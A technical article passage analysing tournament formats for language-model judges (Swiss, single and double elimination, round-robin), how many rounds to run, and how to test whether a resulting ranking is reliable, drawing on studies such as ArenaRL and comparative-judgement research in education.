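The "top ten" are always chosen from a larger group of tied papers. After one round, they are ten of the 600 papers that won their only match, and after five rounds, ten of about 37 unbeaten papers. The top score group wouldn't shrink to ten or fewer until round 7. Si and colleagues don't describe how they chose among tied papers. If their program chose at random, each gap estimates the difference between the whole top and bottom groups from a small sample. If it kept the papers in their original order, as many sorting routines do, the same papers near the start of the list could appear in several top tens,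 and the six gaps would not be separate measurements.

Samples of ten are small for this purpose. Suppose the papers' average review scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. That is close to the 1.16 to 1.34 that the researchers found for the overall scores of ideas in their own human study. The standard error of a gap between two groups of ten is then

√(1.2²/10 + 1.2²/10) ≈ 0.54.

The gap after five rounds is 0.78 larger than after four and 0.43 larger than after six. The standard error of a difference between two independent gaps is about 0.76, so neither difference is convincing.

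Taken together, the six gaps are consistent with the number of rounds having no effect. They average 1.07, and their standard deviation is 0.40, less than the 0.54 expected from sampling error alone. If the true gap were 1.07 after any number of rounds, the largest of six independent measurements would average 1.75, close to the observed maximum of 1.73.

More rounds probably do help, because the gaps tend to rise, by about 0.18 per round with a standard error of 0.13. A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose half the papers are good enough to be accepted, the judge picks the better paper in 71.4 percent of mixed pairs, and it tosses a coin when both papers are of the same kind. If g is the share of good papers in the unbeaten group, the share after another round is

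g² + 2g(1 − g) × 0.714.

The share rises from 50 percent to 61, 71, 80, 87, 92 and 95 percent over six rounds, and the share of good papers in the winless group falls by the same amounts. The expected gap in review scores is proportional to the difference between the two groups. The last column of the table shows the gaps predicted by fitting the single constant of proportionality to the data. They grow with each round, but by less each time. The fitted gaps differ from the observed ones by at most 0.34 points, well within the sampling error. Under this model, five rounds would not be better than six.

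The test shows that the judge is better than chance. All six gaps are positive, and if they are independent, their average is about five standard errors above zero. But because the researchers chose five rounds because it had the largest gap, the gap after five rounds would probably be smaller than 1.73 on new papers.

With the same verdicts, comparing all the unbeaten papers with all the winless ones, instead of ten from each, would have cut the standard error after five rounds from 0.54 to 0.28 and removed the need to choose among tied papers. Repeating the tournament with different random draws would show how much the result varies.

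The five-round setting was also chosen on 1,200 papers but used on about 200 ideas per topic. With 200 ideas, five rounds leave about six unbeaten and 31 with one loss. The human study needed as few as four ideas on some topics, which could all come from the unbeaten group. It needed eleven on factuality, so about five would have to come from the 31 ideas with one loss, chosen by whatever rule broke the tie. The judge was also much less reliable on new ideas than on papers.

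### Twenty rounds for 150 candidates

Georgiev and colleagues chose the number of rounds for *SABER-MATH* by a method with less sampling error. Their judge compared every pair of the 150 candidate problems, which gave an exhaustive ranking. They then counted how many pairs a Swiss tournament put in the opposite order from that ranking, for different numbers of rounds, and averaged the counts.

They chose 20 rounds, near the point where further rounds brought little improvement. After 20 rounds, about 700 of the 11,175 pairs (6.3 percent) were in the opposite order from the exhaustive ranking, a Kendall correlation of about 0.87. Braverman and Mossel use an inequality in their proof that puts the total number of places candidates have moved between one and two times the number of inverted pairs. The average candidate was therefore 5 to 9 places from its position in the exhaustive ranking.

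Twenty rounds are nearly three times the log₂ 150 ≈ 7.2 rounds that a perfect judge would need to find a winner. Each query still takes only 1,500 comparisons, so the benchmark's 1,000 queries take 1.5 million, instead of the roughly 11.2 million needed to compare every pair.

This test measures what a shorter schedule loses compared with a longer one under the same judge. It doesn't measure whether either ranking is right, and any consistent preference in the judge would affect both. The human check partly addresses this. The exhaustive ranking agreed with people only one percentage point more often than the Swiss one, so many of the 700 inversions probably involve problems that are about equally relevant.

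Counting inversions over the whole list also gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. The benchmark depends mainly on the first ten places, so counting only pairs that include one of the top ten would have suited it better and might have led to a different number of rounds.

### From one to three comparisons per answer

Singh and colleagues set the number of comparisons in their tournament as a multiple of the number of answers. For 16 answers, they tried 16, 32 and 48 comparisons. Each comparison involves two answers, so each answer gets an average of two, four or six matches.

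The researchers require at least two opponents per answer in the first phase because one unlucky result can badly misplace an answer with too few matches. For 16 answers, this phase needs at least 16 comparisons, so the smallest budget leaves none for the second phase, which pairs answers with similar scores.

The first phase amounts to the first two rounds of an ordinary Swiss tournament, so it differs less from the second phase than it sounds. After the opening matches, winners have a score of 1 and losers 0, apart from ties. The first phase then pairs each output with the new opponent whose score is closest, so winners mostly meet winners. The three budgets therefore correspond to roughly two, four and six rounds.

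The extra comparisons should probably help most in rounds three and four. After two rounds without ties, about four of the 16 answers are unbeaten. They all have a score of 1, so the program must choose among them without any evidence from the judge. Four rounds would normally leave one unbeaten answer, and the last two rounds mainly provide a chance to correct mistaken judgments.

Singh and colleagues report that accuracy improved or stayed about the same with larger budgets for most models and benchmarks. Their most striking figures come from LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of 131 programming problems, with GPT-OSS-20B both writing and judging the answers. On the hard problems, a 48-comparison tournament chose a correct program 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for a single answer. The gain was 15.4 percentage points on medium problems. On easy ones, single answers were already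 correct 99.3 percent of the time.

These gains come from both writing 16 answers and judging them, so they don't isolate what going from 16 to 48 comparisons adds. They show that selection helps most when the answers differ in quality. On one problem, only one of 16 programs by Qwen3-4B-Instruct was correct. Grading gave it 8 out of 10 and gave a wrong program 10 out of 10. In the tournament with 48 comparisons, the correct program won every match it played and finished first.

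The tournament's lead over random pairing, 76.3 to 72.5 percent with 48 comparisons each, is weak evidence that the tournament is better. On 131 problems, it amounts to 100 correct choices against 95. Even if the two methods differed on only five problems and the tournament was right on all five, coin tosses would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about 6 percent of the time. If they differed on more problems, the evidence is weaker. Because both methods used the same number of comparisons, the result also doesn't show how many rounds to play.

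Choosing an answer is easier than most rankings in that any correct program will do, so the tournament doesn't need to put the correct ones in order. Six rounds may be plenty to choose one of 16 answers but far too few to rank all 16.

### Choosing the number of rounds

The number of rounds should depend on the pool's size, the judge's accuracy, and how much of the ranking the user needs. Users commonly want a shortlist, and the formula for score groups gives a rough rule for that case.

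Suppose the user will keep a share α of the candidates, and a particular good candidate wins each of its matches with probability p. After R rounds, the scores of the whole field have a mean of R/2 and a standard deviation of √R/2. The good candidate averages pR wins, with a standard deviation of √(Rp(1 − p)). For it to reach the shortlist with probability β, the tournament needs about

R = [(z₁ + 2z₂√(p(1 − p))) / (2p − 1)]²

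rounds. Here z₁ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top share α of a normal distribution begins, which is 1.28 for the top tenth. The value of z₂ depends in the same way on the accepted risk of missing the candidate, and is 1.28 for a risk of one in ten.

Suppose the user will read a shortlist of 20 from 200 research ideas, and a good idea wins 75 percent of its matches. The rule gives 23 rounds, or 2,300 matches, for a 90 percent chance that the good idea reaches the shortlist. The next table shows its chances after fewer rounds and for other win rates, calculated from the exact distribution of wins, with ties between ideas broken at random.

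| Rounds | Matches | Wins 60% of matches | Wins 75% of matches | Wins 90% of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 19% | 41% | 73% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 25% | 62% | 95% |
| 15 | 1,500 | 30% | 76% | 99% |
| 23 | 2,300 | 38% | 90% | over 99% |

After five rounds, an idea that wins three quarters of its matches is more likely to miss the shortlist than to reach it. An idea that wins 60 percent of its matches would need 161 rounds for a 90 percent chance, not far short of the 199 rounds of a round-robin. Because of the term 2p − 1, halving the amount by which p exceeds one half roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) reports the same pattern in an algorithm by Yue and Joachims. To find a candidate within ε of the best, the algorithm uses a number of comparisons that grows as n/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

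The value of p should come from matches between good candidates and the opponents they will face. Accuracy on random pairs is too optimistic, because Swiss pairing soon matches good candidates with each other. The 71.4 percent that Si and colleagues measured is accuracy on random pairs, and even that would require about 33 rounds in the example. The rule also treats the judge's mistakes as independent from match to match. If the judge penalizes an idea for its short description, p may be below one half in all of the idea's matches, and extra rounds will only push the idea further down the ranking.

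The rule is also less exact once R exceeds log₂ n, because the score groups at the top become too small to pair within, but it still gives a plausible answer for *SABER-MATH*. If p is 0.78, the judge's rate of agreement with people, a candidate needs about 21 rounds for a 90 percent chance of finishing in the top ten of 150. Georgiev and colleagues arrived at 20 by counting inversions.

If the user needs only the best idea, setting α to 1/200 gives about 54 rounds, or 5,400 matches, but most of those matches are wasted on ideas that have no chance of winning. Stopping after 23 rounds and playing a round-robin among the top 20 takes fewer matches, since the round-robin adds at most 190. An idea that beats each of the others 75 percent of the time would average 14.25 wins in that round-robin. If the other 19 were equal to one another, each would average 9.25.

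This judge cannot put all 200 ideas in the correct order. Identifying one of the 200! possible orders takes about 1,245 bits of information, and a verdict that is right 75 percent of the time provides at most 1 − H(0.75) ≈ 0.19 bits, where H is the formula used earlier for the information in a match. A full ranking therefore needs at least about 6,600 matches, or 66 rounds, even if the judge's errors were independent when it saw the same pair again. If the judge gives only one usable verdict per pair and is no more accurate on distant pairs than on close ones, about 50 of the 199 neighbouring pairs will have a wrong verdict after a full round-robin. A user who wants to rank everything would do better to sort the ideas into a few tiers and use any remaining matches near the boundaries that affect a decision.

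## Round-robin, Swiss and elimination formats compared

Elimination tournaments, or knockouts, drop candidates that have lost and use the remaining matches to compare those that can still win. They need the fewest matches to find a winner, but they leave much of the order below the winner undecided. Experiments that compare them with Swiss and round-robin schedules give conflicting results on how much the format matters, partly because they measured different things.

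### Single elimination, double elimination and seeding

In single elimination, each match removes the loser, and the winners play each other until one candidate is left. A tournament of n candidates therefore takes n − 1 matches.

In double elimination, a candidate is eliminated after its second loss. Candidates with one loss move to a second bracket, and the winner of that bracket meets the unbeaten candidate in the final. If the unbeaten candidate loses, both have one loss, so they play again. With eight candidates, seven must lose twice, which takes 14 matches, or 15 if the eventual winner also loses once.

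| Format | Matches for n candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | Stages in sequence for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | n − 1 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Swiss, log₂ n rounds | (n/2) log₂ n | 12 | 32 | 3 |
| Double elimination | 2n − 2 or 2n − 1 | 14 or 15 | 30 or 31 | 6 or 7 |
| Round-robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 1 |

The last column matters when speed does, because each stage has to wait for the results of the one before.

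Judging each pair in both orders and using a panel of judges multiply the number of calls. Guan and Du's five aspect judges each make two calls per match, so a knockout of eight answers takes 70 calls and a round-robin takes 280. With four candidates, a knockout takes three matches and a round-robin takes six, and saving three matches hardly justifies the lost information.

Seeding arranges the bracket by estimated strength so that the best candidates don't meet early. With eight candidates, the top seed usually plays the eighth, the second plays the seventh, and the top two can meet only in the final. In a random bracket, the best two candidates land in the same half three times in seven, and the second-best then misses the final even with a perfect judge. In one tournament in seven, they meet in the first round, and the second-best finishes tied with the worst. Seeding avoids this, but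 estimating the candidates' strength beforehand takes extra work.

### Five formats for training an agent

*ArenaRL*, from January 2026, compares the most formats. Zhang and colleagues trained a travel-planning agent, based on the open model Qwen3-8B, with rewards from each of five formats. The agent made eight attempts at each query. The judge, Qwen3-Max, compared attempts in pairs, in both orders, and gave each attempt a score. The formats worked as follows:

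- **Round-robin:** 28 comparisons, with the share of matches won deciding the order.
- **One anchor:** 7 comparisons. The agent makes one attempt at temperature 0, and the judge compares each of the other seven with it. The scores from these comparisons give the order.
- **Seeded single elimination:** 14 comparisons. The seven anchor comparisons supply the seeds for a seven-match knockout. Average scores separate attempts that go out in the same round.
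- **Double elimination:** about 14 comparisons, with a random draw.
- **Swiss:** 12 comparisons over three rounds, with Buchholz scores breaking ties.

The trained agents then answered 250 test queries, 50 for each of five tasks, and two judges compared the agents' answers with stored baseline answers. The table gives the agents' win rates, with a separate column for the task of finding places near a given point and a last column that averages the other four tasks.

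| Format | Mean win rate | Nearby search | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 32.9% | 66.3% | 24.5% |
| Seeded single elimination | 32.5% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| Double elimination | 30.2% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Swiss | 28.3% | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| One anchor | 27.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination offers the best balance of performance and compute, since it nearly matches round-robin with half the comparisons. But its whole advantage comes from one task, nearby search. On the other four tasks, the formats score within 1.4 points of each other, and seeded single elimination scores lowest.

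With 50 queries per task, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points. The 23-point gap between Swiss and round-robin on nearby search is probably too large to come from the choice of test queries. But the paper gives only one result per format, so the gap could still come from random variation between training runs.

The experiment measures how good an agent each format produced, not how accurately each format ordered the attempts, although the abstract describes the result as nearly equal accuracy in estimating rewards. Measuring that accuracy would require running all five formats on the same stored attempts and comparing the orders. The design also can't separate the effect of elimination from the effect of seeding, because only the single-elimination bracket had seeds.

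Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two test judges, so a format that passes on its preferences more accurately could score higher in the test even where those preferences are wrong. The test verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9 percent of the time, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

The number of attempts made more difference than the format. With seeded single elimination, raising the group from eight attempts to sixteen lifted the mean win rate from 32.5 to 41.8 percent. The sixteen-attempt tournament takes 30 comparisons per query, about as many as a round-robin among eight attempts, which reached 32.9 percent. However, the agent had to produce twice as many attempts.

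### Turning places into rewards

*ArenaRL* converts an attempt's place k, counted from 0 for the best to N − 1 for the worst, into the reward

r = 1 − k/(N − 1).

*ArenaRL* then standardises the rewards within the group, as GRPO does with grades. Each attempt's standardised reward, called its advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. For eight attempts, the advantages are 1.53, 1.09, 0.65, 0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

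Every group of eight gets these same values, however similar the attempts are. If all eight are equally good, training still pushes the model towards the first and away from the last as hard as if one were excellent and the other useless. These pushes cancel over many groups and only add noise if chance decides the order, but they add up if the judge has a consistent preference. For example, a judge that favours longer plans would keep giving the longest of eight equally good plans an advantage close to 1.53.

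Another weakness of single elimination here is that four of the eight attempts go out in the first round, so their places depend on their average scores. The best of the four gets −0.22 and the worst −1.53, and this large difference rests on the kind of small gap in grades that the tournament was meant to avoid relying on. Giving all four the average of those values, about −0.87, would avoid ranking them without evidence from the matches.

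### Choosing one answer out of eight

Guan and Du compared three formats for choosing among answers that a model had already written, so training could not affect the result. They used two chess tasks with 300 problems each. In the first, the model completes the last move of a game with a legal destination square. In the second, it suggests a move for White, and the chess engine Stockfish evaluates the resulting position in pawns.

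| Method | Legal moves, GPT-5.2 | Legal moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Move quality, GPT-5.2 | Move quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 57.33% | 96.00% | 1.378 | 0.018 |
| Single elimination | 70.00% | 98.67% | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Swiss, three rounds | 70.33% | 98.00% | 1.940 | 0.173 |
| Double elimination | 72.33% | 99.00% | 1.905 | 0.194 |

All three tournament formats did much better than taking a single answer, and the differences between them were small. The differences between single elimination and Swiss must be noise, because with eight candidates and no draws, the matches between unbeaten candidates in three Swiss rounds form a knockout. The other five Swiss matches are between candidates that have already lost a match, so they can't change who finishes unbeaten and help only with ranking the rest.

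The bracket draw mattered about as much as the format. Over the five random brackets that Guan and Du tried, GPT-5.2's accuracy on legal moves ranged from 68.67 to 71.33 percent, and its move quality from 1.982 to 2.104 pawns. The 1.982 in the table equals the worst of the five draws, and their average of 2.048 is higher than the results for both other formats. Double elimination beat the best bracket in only one of the four columns, by three problems out of 300.

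A full round-robin did make a difference. Guan and Du ran all 28 matches for each legal-move problem with GPT-5.2's answers and chose the answer with the most wins. Accuracy was 75.67 percent, against a ceiling of 80 percent, because on the remaining problems none of the eight answers was right. In numbers of problems:

| Format | Correct choices, out of 240 solvable problems | Missed |
|---|---|---|
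| Single elimination | 210 | 30 |
| Swiss, three rounds | 211 | 29 |
| Double elimination | 217 | 23 |
| Round-robin | 227 | 13 |

The researchers read this as confirmation that single elimination captures most of the available signal. It does, but the round-robin removed more than half of the knockout's avoidable mistakes, using four times as many calls. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer would be. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on at least 98 percent of problems under every format, so a round-robin would have had almost no mistakes left to correct.

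### Keeping the best few

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) required a reliable shortlist instead of one winner. Its system writes ten reward programs for a game-playing agent, trains an agent with each, and has a model that can read images compare recordings of the agents' play. The best programs then serve as examples for improving the others.

Three formats were tested on the same recordings from two points in training: a round-robin, a five-round Swiss tournament, and "king of the hill", where the winner of each match stays on to face the next challenger. The numbers in the last two columns of the table identify the agents.

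| Format | Matches, both points | Cost, both points | Top three after 1 million steps | Top three after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King of the hill | 18 | $2.97 | 1, 7, 9 | 5, 8, 7 |
| Swiss | 49 | $8.48 | 7, 1, 5 | 8, 5, 1 |
| Round-robin | 90 | $15.40 | 7, 5, 9 | 8, 5, 1 |

After 10 million steps, Swiss gave the same top three as the round-robin, with little more than half the matches. But this was an easy case, because agents 5 and 8 had succeeded in all three recorded games and none of the others had succeeded in more than one. Even king of the hill ranked those two at the top. After 1 million steps, when every agent was still failing, Swiss produced the same winner as the round-robin but only one of the other two agents in its top three. Each format was run only once at each point, so the test supports Swiss pairing mainly where the leaders are clearly better than the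 rest.

King of the hill needs few matches but favors candidates that enter late. If ten candidates are equally good, the last to enter needs only one win to finish first, a chance of 1 in 2, while each of the first two needs nine wins in a row, a chance of 1 in 512. Single elimination uses the same number of matches without this bias.

Triantafyllidis and colleagues also continued training with each format's selections. Swiss produced better agents than the round-robin, even though both formats had chosen the same top three at the later point. The researchers accept that this doesn't show that Swiss is more accurate. The same caution applies to *ArenaRL*, which compares its formats only by the trained agents.

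Changing the judge saved more money than changing the format. In repeated Swiss tournaments on the 10-million-step recordings, GPT-5 Mini put agents 5 and 8 in the top two all three times for about $0.52 per tournament. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort did the same for $3.97. Price alone was a poor guide, since GPT-4.1 Mini cost $0.93 and never put either agent first.

### Pooling many small tournaments

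When the candidates are whole models, a tournament can repeat each match-up on many prompts, so leaving out some match-ups on each prompt loses less information. For *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen and colleagues ran four Swiss rounds among twelve counsellor models for each of 100 simulated clients. Each model took part in 800 session comparisons, counting both orders, whereas a round-robin would have needed 2,200.

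In a test on six models, the final ratings from the Swiss format, with 600 comparisons per model, did not differ significantly from those of the round-robin, with 1,000. The test was easier than the full tournament because its three rounds matched each model with three of its five possible opponents for every client, while in the full tournament each model meets only four of eleven.

*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) instead draws a new random single-elimination bracket for each of 500 prompts and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts. One bracket gives little information about any model except the winner, but over 500 random brackets each model meets many opponents, and the effects of unlucky draws largely cancel. With 19 models, this takes 9,000 matches, compared with 9,500 for comparing every model with one fixed opponent and 85,500 for a round-robin.

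The judges were models from 2024, and the table gives the median rank correlation with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Pooled knockouts | Fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.933 | 0.912 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.850 | 0.820 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.811 | 0.756 |

The gain from using knockouts instead of a fixed opponent was tiny for the strongest judges and larger for weaker ones, but there were exceptions. With 250 prompts and GPT-4o as judge, the fixed opponent was slightly ahead, at 0.963 to 0.960, and two very small judges also did worse with knockouts.

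Son and colleagues' simulation favours knockouts more clearly, but its printed formula for the judge is flawed. It multiplies a model's true chance of winning by the judge's accuracy, so the two models' chances add up to that accuracy instead of 1. With a judge accuracy of 0.6, the first of two equal models would win only 30 percent of the time, which builds an order bias into the simulation.

### Adding one model to a finished ranking

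Usually, a leaderboard needs to add one new model to those already ranked. A round-robin would compare the new model with all of them. Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which borrows from binary search and needs fewer comparisons. The new model plays one opponent, a Bradley-Terry fit estimates its strength, and the next opponent is a model close to that estimate.

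Placing a new model in a ranking by binary search takes about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number of models including the new one. With 20 models, that means five opponents instead of 19. Building the whole ranking this way, one model at a time, would take 69 pairings, compared with 190 for a round-robin.

Xu and colleagues tested SWIM on random subsets of their 20 models, again with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and ran 2,000 trials for each subset size. SWIM's agreement with the human ranking was almost identical to the round-robin's, and both agreed with it more closely than did comparing every model against a fixed opponent.

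The method depends on pooling verdicts across 805 instructions at each of the five steps, so a step rarely moves the newcomer in the wrong direction. When placing a single answer, each step would depend on one verdict. If the judge is right 75 percent of the time, all five steps would be right only 24 percent of the time.

Son and colleagues found that a placement method similar to binary search was less reliable than comparing the newcomer with the top model. This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' result, or at least limits it. SWIM may recover better from a misleading comparison because it refits the newcomer's strength after each opponent, whereas a plain binary search never returns to the half of the ranking it has ruled out. Neither study compares the two methods directly.

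### Why the results differ

Guan and Du needed only one right answer from their ranking, so an unlucky draw often did no harm. But *ArenaRL* bases rewards on all eight places, so a strong attempt that loses in the first round receives an undeserved penalty. Seeding should therefore matter more in *ArenaRL*.

Seeding helps only if the seeds reflect how good the attempts are. Each seed in *ArenaRL* comes from a single comparison with the anchor, and the seeds should become more random as training makes the attempts more alike. Seeding also uses half the comparisons. Nobody has tested whether seven extra comparisons help more when used for seeding or for additional matches, or whether Swiss and double elimination would perform as well if they were seeded too.

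When several candidates are good, the choice of format can matter very little. In Guan and Du's legal-move test with GPT-5.2, the judges preferred the right answer to a wrong one in 87.9 percent of matches. If their errors are independent, a knockout among eight candidates with a random draw returns a right answer 68 percent of the time when only one is right, 87 percent when two are right, and 97 percent when four are. Extra matches help mainly when only one answer is right. In that case, a round-robin would succeed about 82 percent of the time if the judges choose at random between wrong answers.

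The judge's accuracy matters too, but not in a simple way. The next table assumes one right answer among eight and independent errors.

| Right answer beats a wrong one | Single elimination, or three Swiss rounds | Double elimination |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 25% |
| 70% | 34% | 43% |
| 80% | 51% | 66% |
| 90% | 73% | 89% |
| 95% | 86% | 97% |

Double elimination helps most when the judge is good but not perfect, because a second chance is of little use with a very weak judge and seldom needed with a nearly perfect one.

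With a judge that is 87.9 percent accurate, double elimination would find the only correct answer 84 percent of the time, slightly more often than a round-robin with twice as many matches. Yet the round-robin did better in Guan and Du's experiment. Repeated mistakes by the judge may be part of the reason. A candidate that returns from the second bracket may have to beat the opponent that defeated it earlier, and it will lose again if the judge gives the same wrong verdict. In a round-robin, each candidate faces seven different opponents, so a persistent mistake about one of them takes away only one win.

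The judges in the two tests with stored candidates were fairly accurate. The judge in *WATERFALL* preferred the more successful agent in 93.9 percent of comparisons where the success rates differed. Research ideas are harder to judge, and none of these format comparisons used a task where the judge is as unreliable as it was on Si and colleagues' papers.

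## How to tell whether a finished ranking can be trusted

A trustworthy ranking is reliable, meaning it comes out the same if the tournament is run again, and valid, meaning it matches the candidates' real quality. A ranking can be reliable without being valid. A team can test reliability using only the judge, but testing validity requires outside evidence, such as human verdicts or candidates of known quality.

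### The reliability coefficient

Educational testing has long experience with this problem. Examiners rank essays and portfolios by comparing them in pairs, a method called comparative judgement, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts. Their usual measure of reliability is the scale separation reliability,

SSR = (V − M) / V,

where V is the variance of the fitted strengths and M is their average squared standard error. It estimates how much of the spread in strengths reflects real differences, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the earlier four-round tournament of candidates P to W, V and M are both about 1.6, so the coefficient is about zero.

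Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, developed a version of pairwise comparison that chooses pairs by their scores so far, and described it in full in 2012. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) sets out Pollitt's case. Comparing two pieces of work cancels out differences in examiners' strictness, because a strict examiner and a lenient one can still agree on which is better. Matching works of similar quality should also save effort, since computerised tests that pick each question to suit the student's estimated ability had already cut the number of questions by half or more.

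In a 2009 trial, 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The first four rounds used Swiss pairing, and later rounds matched portfolios with similar fitted strengths. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6 percent of the possible pairs. The SSR was 0.95, which is very high for a school examination.

Tom Bramley then tested the method by simulation. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that pairing by score can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random verdicts, for which the correct value is zero. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (2022) cites a less extreme result from Bramley's 2015 report, in which a true reliability of 0.70 could appear as 0.95.

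Adaptive pairing also inflated the SSR when the judges were real examiners. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) compared a ranking of English essays from adaptive pairs with one from non-adaptive pairs. Examiners also compared a subset of the essays in a round-robin, to measure how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. The adaptive ranking had an SSR of 0.97, which fell to 0.82 after correction, and the non-adaptive ranking had an SSR of 0.70. The final analysis, published in 2019, gave 0.84 for the corrected adaptive ranking and 0.72 for the non-adaptive one.

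Adaptive pairing may therefore have improved reliability, but by much less than the raw coefficient suggested. It didn't improve validity, since the non-adaptive ranking correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

### How pairing by score inflates the coefficient

Pairing by score raises the SSR mainly by spreading out the fitted strengths. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reanalysed the essay data, where the published strengths had a standard deviation of 4.65 with adaptive pairs, 1.77 with random pairs and 1.52 with all the data combined. If the typical standard error is 0.8, the SSR is 0.72 for a standard deviation of 1.52 and 0.97 for 4.65.

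The spread grows because each fitted strength depends on the opponents' strengths. A candidate that wins three of four matches against average opponents gets a strength of about 1.1 (ln 3). If its opponents all have a strength of 1, the same record gives it 2.1. Swiss pairing matches candidates with similar scores, so high scorers raise each other's fitted strengths and low scorers lower each other's.

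That would be right if the high scorers really were better, but after a few rounds many of them have just been lucky. A weak candidate that happens to meet two weaker ones starts with two wins, and its estimated strength may take several more matches to come back down. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, add that pairing by score makes contradictory evidence less likely. An early winner seldom meets the early losers, some of which might have beaten it.

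Hamilton and Tawn show that the Bradley-Terry fit can't by itself correct for the effect of adaptive pairing. The same set of verdicts gives the same estimated strengths whether the pairs were chosen randomly or adaptively, but adaptive pairing makes verdicts that lead to extreme estimates more likely.

They simulated tournaments of 100 candidates over 20 rounds and tried four kinds of regularisation. With random pairs, all four recovered the true spread of strengths well. With Swiss pairs, three of them overestimated it, including the imaginary average opponent. The fourth adds a tiny fraction of a win in each direction between every two candidates, including those that never met. It estimated the spread about right in the simulations, but the real essays required a stronger setting. That setting shrank the strengths too much when the pairs were random.

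Verhavert and colleagues note that the inflation matters less to someone who needs only the order. However, a high coefficient could lead a team to stop early or trust the order too much. Verhavert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which comparative judgement needed at least 14 comparisons per work for an SSR of 0.70 and 37 for 0.90, far more than the five rounds that Si and colleagues used.

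The developers of Pollitt's software later reduced this inflation of the SSR by keeping a minimum gap in strength between paired works. They recommend a gap of 1.5 to 2.5 units, at which the stronger work wins 82 to 92 percent of the time, and at least 12 to 15 rounds before trusting the SSR. Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 units with 15 rounds would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the effort.

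A team can measure the inflation in its own tournament without calling the judge, by running the same pairing and scoring program many times with coin tosses for verdicts and calculating the SSR each time. If coin tosses often give an SSR of 0.80, then 0.85 from the real judge is weak evidence that the ranking can be trusted.

### Running the tournament again

A more direct test of reliability is to repeat the tournament with a new random first round and compare the two orders. Kimbell describes a case in which two panels ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. With an SSR of 0.95, the two rankings should have correlated at about that level, but they correlated at only 0.64. Some of the gap may reflect real disagreement between the panels. In two studies of mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the SSR of about 0.9.

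*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies) names split-halves reliability as the other widely used estimate. It is calculated by dividing the judgements into two halves and comparing the resulting scales. For a Swiss tournament, rerunning the whole tournament is a stricter test, because both halves of a single tournament depend on the same early results.

The winner can change between reruns even if the judge never changes a verdict. Suppose eight candidates, labeled A to H from best to worst, play three Swiss rounds. The judge picks the better candidate in every match, except that it always prefers D to A. The table lists each match's winner first and, after round 1, shows only matches between unbeaten candidates.

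| Run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unbeaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–F, B–D, C–H, E–G | A–C, B–E | A–B | A |
| 2 | D–A, B–G, C–E, F–H | B–D, C–F | B–C | B |
| 3 | A–C, B–F, D–H, E–G | A–B, D–E | D–A | D |

Across all possible draws, A finishes unbeaten 55 percent of the time, B 30 percent, D 11 percent and C 4 percent. Three runs would all give the same winner only about 20 percent of the time, so even so few will usually reveal the problem.

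With eight candidates, a round-robin is better. A and B win six matches each, and A has beaten B. In larger pools, the useful result of the reruns is how often each candidate reaches the shortlist. A candidate that reaches it in nine of ten runs is a safer choice than one that came first once.

### Reversing the prompts and resampling the matches

To test for position bias, a team can replay the same matches with the candidates in the opposite order. If the pairs changed too, a change in the ranking could come from the new pairings. If the judge runs at a temperature above 0, the team also needs to replay the matches in the original order to see how much the ranking changes by chance.

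*Ideation Arena* reports a check of this kind, with 500 comparisons for each of eleven judges. The overall-quality rankings from the two presentation orders had a Spearman correlation of 0.942. Rankings based on pooled verdicts can agree this well even if many individual verdicts flip, so this result is little evidence that a ranking is reliable when each pair meets only once.

Resampling tests how much the ranking depends on a few verdicts. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws matches at random from those already played, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original tournament. Each resample leaves out about 37 percent of the matches. Refitting the ranking to each of 1,000 resamples gives 1,000 places for each candidate, and the middle 95 percent of them form an interval for its rank. *Ideation Arena* uses 1,000 resamples to put intervals on its ratings, which works well because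 each system took part in more than 400 matches.

The bootstrap is much less informative after a short Swiss tournament. It can drop or repeat a verdict, but it can't turn a win into a loss. In run 3 above, D would remain unbeaten in every resample, even though it wins only 11 percent of reruns. Resampling also keeps the original pairings, so it can't show how a different first round might have changed the ranking.

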